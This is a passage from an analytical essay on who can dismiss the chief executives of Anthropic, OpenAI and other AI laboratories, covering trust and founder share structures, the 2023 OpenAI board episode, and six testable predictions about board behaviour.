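Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, describes two special shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds one and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The other, held by a company that seven co-founders jointly own, carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic planned to issue the founders' share just before the offering was complete, and it announced the completion on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026).

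The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the board as it stood in early October. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair. Investors had elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

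That vacancy keeps the trust's directors from dismissing the chief executive on their own. Under Delaware's default rule, a board with seven seats needs four directors present to hold a valid meeting, so the trust's three directors cannot meet by themselves. If all six directors attend, a removal takes four votes, and the trust's three would need Razavi or one of the Amodeis to vote with them. Once the trust fills the seat, its four directors can remove the chief executive without anyone else, but only if all four agree.

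The charter in force before the offering also let the chief executive break a tied vote, unless he had a conflict of interest. He would surely have a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tie would leave him in office even if he couldn't break it. The rule could help him earlier, for example if the board split evenly over whether to hire investigators.

Unlike an ordinary coalition, the trust can replace a director who refuses to go along. The trustees may therefore matter more than the directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names four, with a fifth seat empty:

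- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

If the trustees decide by majority, three people could replace most of the board. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The founders helped choose the first five in 2023, including Christiano and Shah, and only Shah remains.

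Before joining Anthropic's oversight trust, Stubbs advised Harvard on AI and helped its staff and students get access to Anthropic's Claude models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). This is a weak connection by the standards of the research on social ties, since it involves no shared school, employer or board.

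A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote their share. Otherwise, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders, who then decide the matter. If all seven founders vote on a yes-or-no question, there is always a majority, so this rule applies mainly when a founder abstains or has left. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, points out that an eighth co-founder has no part in the share.

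The trust's power also has limits. Under its 2023 design, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls this a failsafe and adds that the required majority was to grow over time. The 2026 filing creates a class of shares for employees, with votes on a few matters and no financial value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic staff who side with the founders against the trustees therefore have votes, whereas OpenAI's staff in 2023 could only threaten to leave.

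### When a founder outvotes everyone

At some laboratories the other directors cannot remove the chief executive even if they all agree. According to press reports from 2025, Mira Murati, who founded Thinking Machines Lab after leaving OpenAI, has one more vote on its board than all the other directors combined. On a board of five, she would have five votes and the others four. Delaware law allows a company's charter to give one director more votes than another.

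The result is much the same at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg's super-voting shares give him a majority of shareholder votes. He could therefore replace directors who dismissed him.

| | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Group | Anthropic | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | 11, if nobody else has left | 9, on the same assumption | 6 in October, with one vacancy | Not known |
| Co-option | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.67 | Close to 1 |
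| Known ties | Nine directors also sit on the company's board; Christiano is a former employee | All nine also sit on the Foundation's board | CEO and chair are siblings; one director's firm is an investor | Not known |
| Outside careers | Banking, software, medicine, the military, AI research | The same, without the two AI researchers | Media, finance, drugs, venture capital | Not known |
| Who chooses directors | The Foundation's directors | The Foundation | The trust (four seats), the founders' share (three) | Not known |
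| Who can dismiss the CEO | The Foundation, by replacing company directors | A majority of directors | A majority of directors, which the trust can replace | Nobody without the founder's consent, if the reports are right |

Co-option, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, is not very informative about the board of a company run by its founder. At Anthropic it is 4/6, because the two Amodeis are founders and the other four directors are not. Hastings counts the same as a friend picked by the chief executive would, even though the trust chose him and only the trust can remove him.

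Faultline research gives no clear prediction for Anthropic either. The trust's directors ran large companies and the Amodeis built an AI laboratory, so the board divides by profession, which is associated with stricter treatment of the chief executive in Shin and You's data. But the board also divides by family, which is associated with protecting the chief executive in the Belgian data.

### What happened at OpenAI in November 2023

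In 2023 the nonprofit's board controlled the company directly. It had three insiders and three outsiders. The insiders were Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The outsiders were D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On November 17 Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed him and Brockman from the board. Murati, then the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, but two days later the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, who came from outside the company.

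Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, and the threat was credible because Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered them jobs. Murati and Sutskever signed the staff's letter, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned four days after losing the job. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors. A later independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety.

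The best evidence of how the majority formed is a deposition that Sutskever gave in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with him. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo about Altman. Most of its screenshots came from Murati. He set the memo to delete itself after he sent it because he feared Altman would find out. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal.

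Sutskever gave this testimony almost two years later in a hostile lawsuit, and memory and self-interest may have distorted it. But his account of waiting fits the changes in the board. Three directors had left earlier in 2023: Reid Hoffman, who cited his other AI investments; Will Hurd, who ran for president; and Shivon Zilis. Their departures reduced the board from nine directors to six and the votes needed to remove Altman from five to four, the number who voted to remove him. The departures therefore made his removal possible, even if none of the three left because of him.

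| Finding | The vote | Sutskever's switch | The reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards dismiss CEOs after poor results | Missed | – | – |
| Boards with little co-option act more readily | Predicted | – | Missed |
| Directors with ties to the CEO protect the CEO | Missed | Predicted | – |
| Executives on the board risk most by opposing the CEO | Missed | Predicted | – |
| An executive's evidence helps directors to act | Predicted | – | – |
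| Staff approval protects a CEO | Missed | Predicted | Predicted |
| A removal is fragile without a ready successor | – | – | Predicted |
| Counting the votes needed | Predicted | – | Missed |

Research on performance is the least able to explain Altman's dismissal. When the board dismissed him, OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. No method that relies on share prices or profits would have identified him as at risk. Huang, Maharjan and Thakor's work on disagreement fits better, but it concerns investors who disagree with a chief executive's decisions, and OpenAI's investors wanted Altman back.

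Co-option, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, fits the case better. Only Toner, one of OpenAI's six directors, had joined after Altman became chief executive, so co-option was 1/6, or 0.17. That is low for any company and consistent with a board that felt free to act, but it doesn't explain why the board acted that autumn.

The findings about executives explain Sutskever's conduct best. He worked with Altman and Brockman every day, so the research on ties would have predicted that he would defend Altman. He also had more information than the outside directors and more to lose, as Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu assume of insiders. Before the vote, his knowledge seems to have mattered more than his exposure to his colleagues, but afterwards this reversed. Murati similarly supplied evidence, became interim chief executive, and then sided with the staff.

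Counting votes does not explain the reversal. The majority had made its decision harder to undo by removing Altman and Brockman from the board, because reinstating Altman then needed three of the four remaining directors. Sutskever's switch supplied one vote. The three outside directors could still have outvoted him, but under pressure they agreed to a bargain in which Altman came back and two of them gave up their seats. Altman accepted an investigation and did not return to the board until the following March.

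This is a weak test because, with eight findings and three events, some of the findings were bound to fit, and it is easy to choose those once the outcome is known. A fair test would require predictions written down in October 2023. The misses are still useful because most of them come from studies of shareholders' boards, where directors can judge the company's performance by its share price and the staff have no say.

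### What carries over from listed companies

Directors of a nonprofit or a trust own no shares, which in Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model makes them less likely to speak against the chief executive unless the chief executive has little power to punish them. In the earlier example, with $20,000 to gain and $80,000 to lose, each director needed to be 80% sure of a majority. If a removal were worth only the equivalent of $5,000 to one of the trust's directors at Anthropic, all of it in reputation, and the expected penalty were also $5,000, that director would need to be only 50% sure. Whether directors without shares are more likely to speak than those with shares therefore depends on which falls further, the stake or the penalty, and nobody has measured either at an AI laboratory.

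A mission also makes performance harder to judge. Directors of a software company can mostly agree on whether a revenue figure is good, but directors of OpenAI's Foundation may disagree about whether the fast release of a powerful model is a success at all. Strong differences of that kind can produce the deadlock that Donaldson and colleagues describe. Anthropic's directors have had a public share price to react to only since November 2026, and it measures the company's financial value rather than its progress on its mission.

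Among employees, large equity stakes probably make the biggest difference. Most of the staff in the Glassdoor studies presumably had little to gain or lose from a dismissal, but OpenAI's employees in 2023 were expecting a share sale that might have collapsed without Altman. The amounts are now larger. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83, though each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

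A stock market listing may change how employees apply pressure. Before a listing, they can usually sell shares only when the company arranges it, so they share an interest in keeping the chief executive who arranges the sales. After a listing, they can sell on their own once any initial restrictions end. This should lead to fewer letters from employees and a faster fall in the share price. Nvidia had both a petition and a falling share price, which suggests that the two can also occur together.

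Governments can also matter, as they did for Nvidia. At OpenAI their role is partly formal, because state attorneys general oversee nonprofits and set conditions for the 2025 restructuring. Those conditions currently protect the Foundation's power. Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked to have the conditions changed. Directors who rely on the Foundation's authority should therefore not assume it is permanent.

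Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it is exempt from the requirement for an independent majority that Coles and colleagues used as their natural experiment. Its trust may well supply such a majority anyway. But evidence from companies that an exchange forced to add independent directors does not show what happens when trustees choose them.

### Six predictions

The following predictions assume that the rules stay roughly as they are.

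1. A move against the chief executive of OpenAI or Anthropic will more likely begin with a dispute over honesty or safety than with poor financial results. Directors chosen to protect a mission have little reason to dismiss a chief executive for a bad quarter, and they need information from inside the company before they can judge anything else. This is a stretch, because it relies mainly on one case and contradicts most of the turnover literature. A dismissal that followed a long fall in revenue or the share price, with no such dispute, would count against it.

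2. If a majority forms, the first director to abandon it will be someone who works at the laboratory. Such a director meets angry colleagues every day, while an outsider can turn off the phone. The evidence is an assumption in a model plus Sutskever. A contested dismissal in which outside directors gave way first, while an executive on the board held firm, would be strong evidence against it. On the membership described above, Altman is the only executive on OpenAI's boards. The kind of director who both made the 2023 vote possible and then deserted it is no longer there, which should make a new majority harder to assemble and steadier once it exists.

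3. A board that dismisses a popular founder by a single vote, with only an interim replacement, will probably reverse itself within a month if most of the staff or the largest investors openly revolt. The costs arrive at once, and the benefits of a new leader come later. The evidence is direct, in that OpenAI itself is an example, but it consists of a handful of cases that became famous because the leader returned. A laboratory whose board withstood such a revolt for a year would count against the prediction. A suspension before the final decision, as at Market Basket in 2025, should lower the risk.

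4. OpenAI's directors will restrain Altman through the safety committee before they try to remove him, and Kolter and Christiano will object more often than Vélez and Vince. Halting a release takes fewer people than a dismissal and is easier to undo. Kolter and Christiano also have reputations among researchers, who can see what they say, whereas people who ran other companies were the least likely to dissent in Jiang and colleagues' Chinese data. That is a long way from San Francisco, and Chinese board proposals are mostly routine. If either banker publicly opposed Altman over a release that the two researchers had approved, the prediction would have failed.

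5. At Anthropic, a serious conflict over the chief executive will show first in who joins or leaves the trust, or in whom it puts on the board. The legal documents are direct evidence that the trustees have this power, but there is no evidence at all of how they would use it in a dispute. The prediction would be wrong if the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, or refused to, against the known wishes of most trustees and then kept their seats.

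6. Where a founder controls the vote, disagreements among directors will have almost no effect on who runs the company. Directors who object will resign or stay silent. The voting arithmetic supports this directly, at least for a formal removal. If such a founder lost the job to a board vote and was still out a year later without having agreed to go, it would be wrong.

The last prediction concerns votes, but founders can lose their jobs in other ways. Travis Kalanick resigned as Uber's chief executive in 2017 because several large investors demanded it, although he and his allies reportedly held most of the votes. People who supply the money, chips or staff a founder needs can put pressure on the founder regardless of the company's charter. If a laboratory has to keep raising billions of dollars for computing power, its investors may have more influence than the founder's share of the votes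 suggests.

Voting control also makes the founders' relationships with one another more important. Four of seven people must agree on how to vote Anthropic's founders' share, so a split among them could matter more than a split among the directors the share elects. Research on boards offers little guidance here because it rarely covers groups of equals who jointly hold one vote.

Christiano's appointment bears on the fourth prediction in another way. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that in November Christiano said laboratories should stop some of their work on algorithms "right now", so a colleague with similar doubts now knows of at least one possible ally. But Christiano criticises the whole industry, and his statement on joining the board expressly neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's own safety practices. A director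 who agrees with him about AI may still think Altman is the best person to run the company.

### Two readings of a quiet board

If neither OpenAI nor Anthropic dismisses its chief executive over the next five years, the reason could be that oversight works, with directors asking hard questions in private and the chief executive changing course before anyone has to vote. It could also be that the board is captured, meaning that the people who would have objected have left, never joined or expect to lose a vote.

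The absence of a dismissal is only weak evidence of whether a board is sound or captured. If a sound board has a 4% chance of dismissing its chief executive each year and a captured board has a 1% chance, the probability of five years without a dismissal is 82% for the sound board and 95% for the captured one. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would be only 54% sure that the board was captured after seeing five years without a dismissal.

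Smaller acts are more informative because sound boards should perform them more often. Suppose a sound board has a 50% chance of publicly overruling its chief executive on something important, such as a model release, within five years, and a captured board has a 10% chance. Five years without such an act would raise the same person's estimate that the board is captured from 50% to 64%, while one such act would lower it to 17%. This is also a reason to publish the safety committee's decisions, since outsiders can't learn from interventions they never hear about.

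OpenAI's boards give some support to each reading. The safety committee can stop releases, and one of its members has publicly said that the company is not on track. Both are hard to explain if the chief executive shaped the board to be docile. The overlap between the boards and the arrival of two bankers before a possible listing support the other reading. Nearly all the directors also joined under Altman, most of them after seeing what happened to the people who dismissed him. The boards' formal powers look stronger than in 2023, but the directors seem less likely to use them to dismiss him.

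Anthropic is harder to judge because its trust has never had a public dispute with the founders. The trustees own no shares and can replace most of the board, so they could be unusually strict supervisors. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management, so they act mainly by choosing directors. Yet by early October the trust had left one of its four board seats empty for more than four months, during which its directors could not form a majority without the founders or an investor. If the trustees had expected to need a majority, they would presumably have filled the seat sooner, although they may have been looking for the right person. How soon they fill it, and whether they choose someone the founders would not have picked, will be better evidence about the trust than another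 year without a dismissal.
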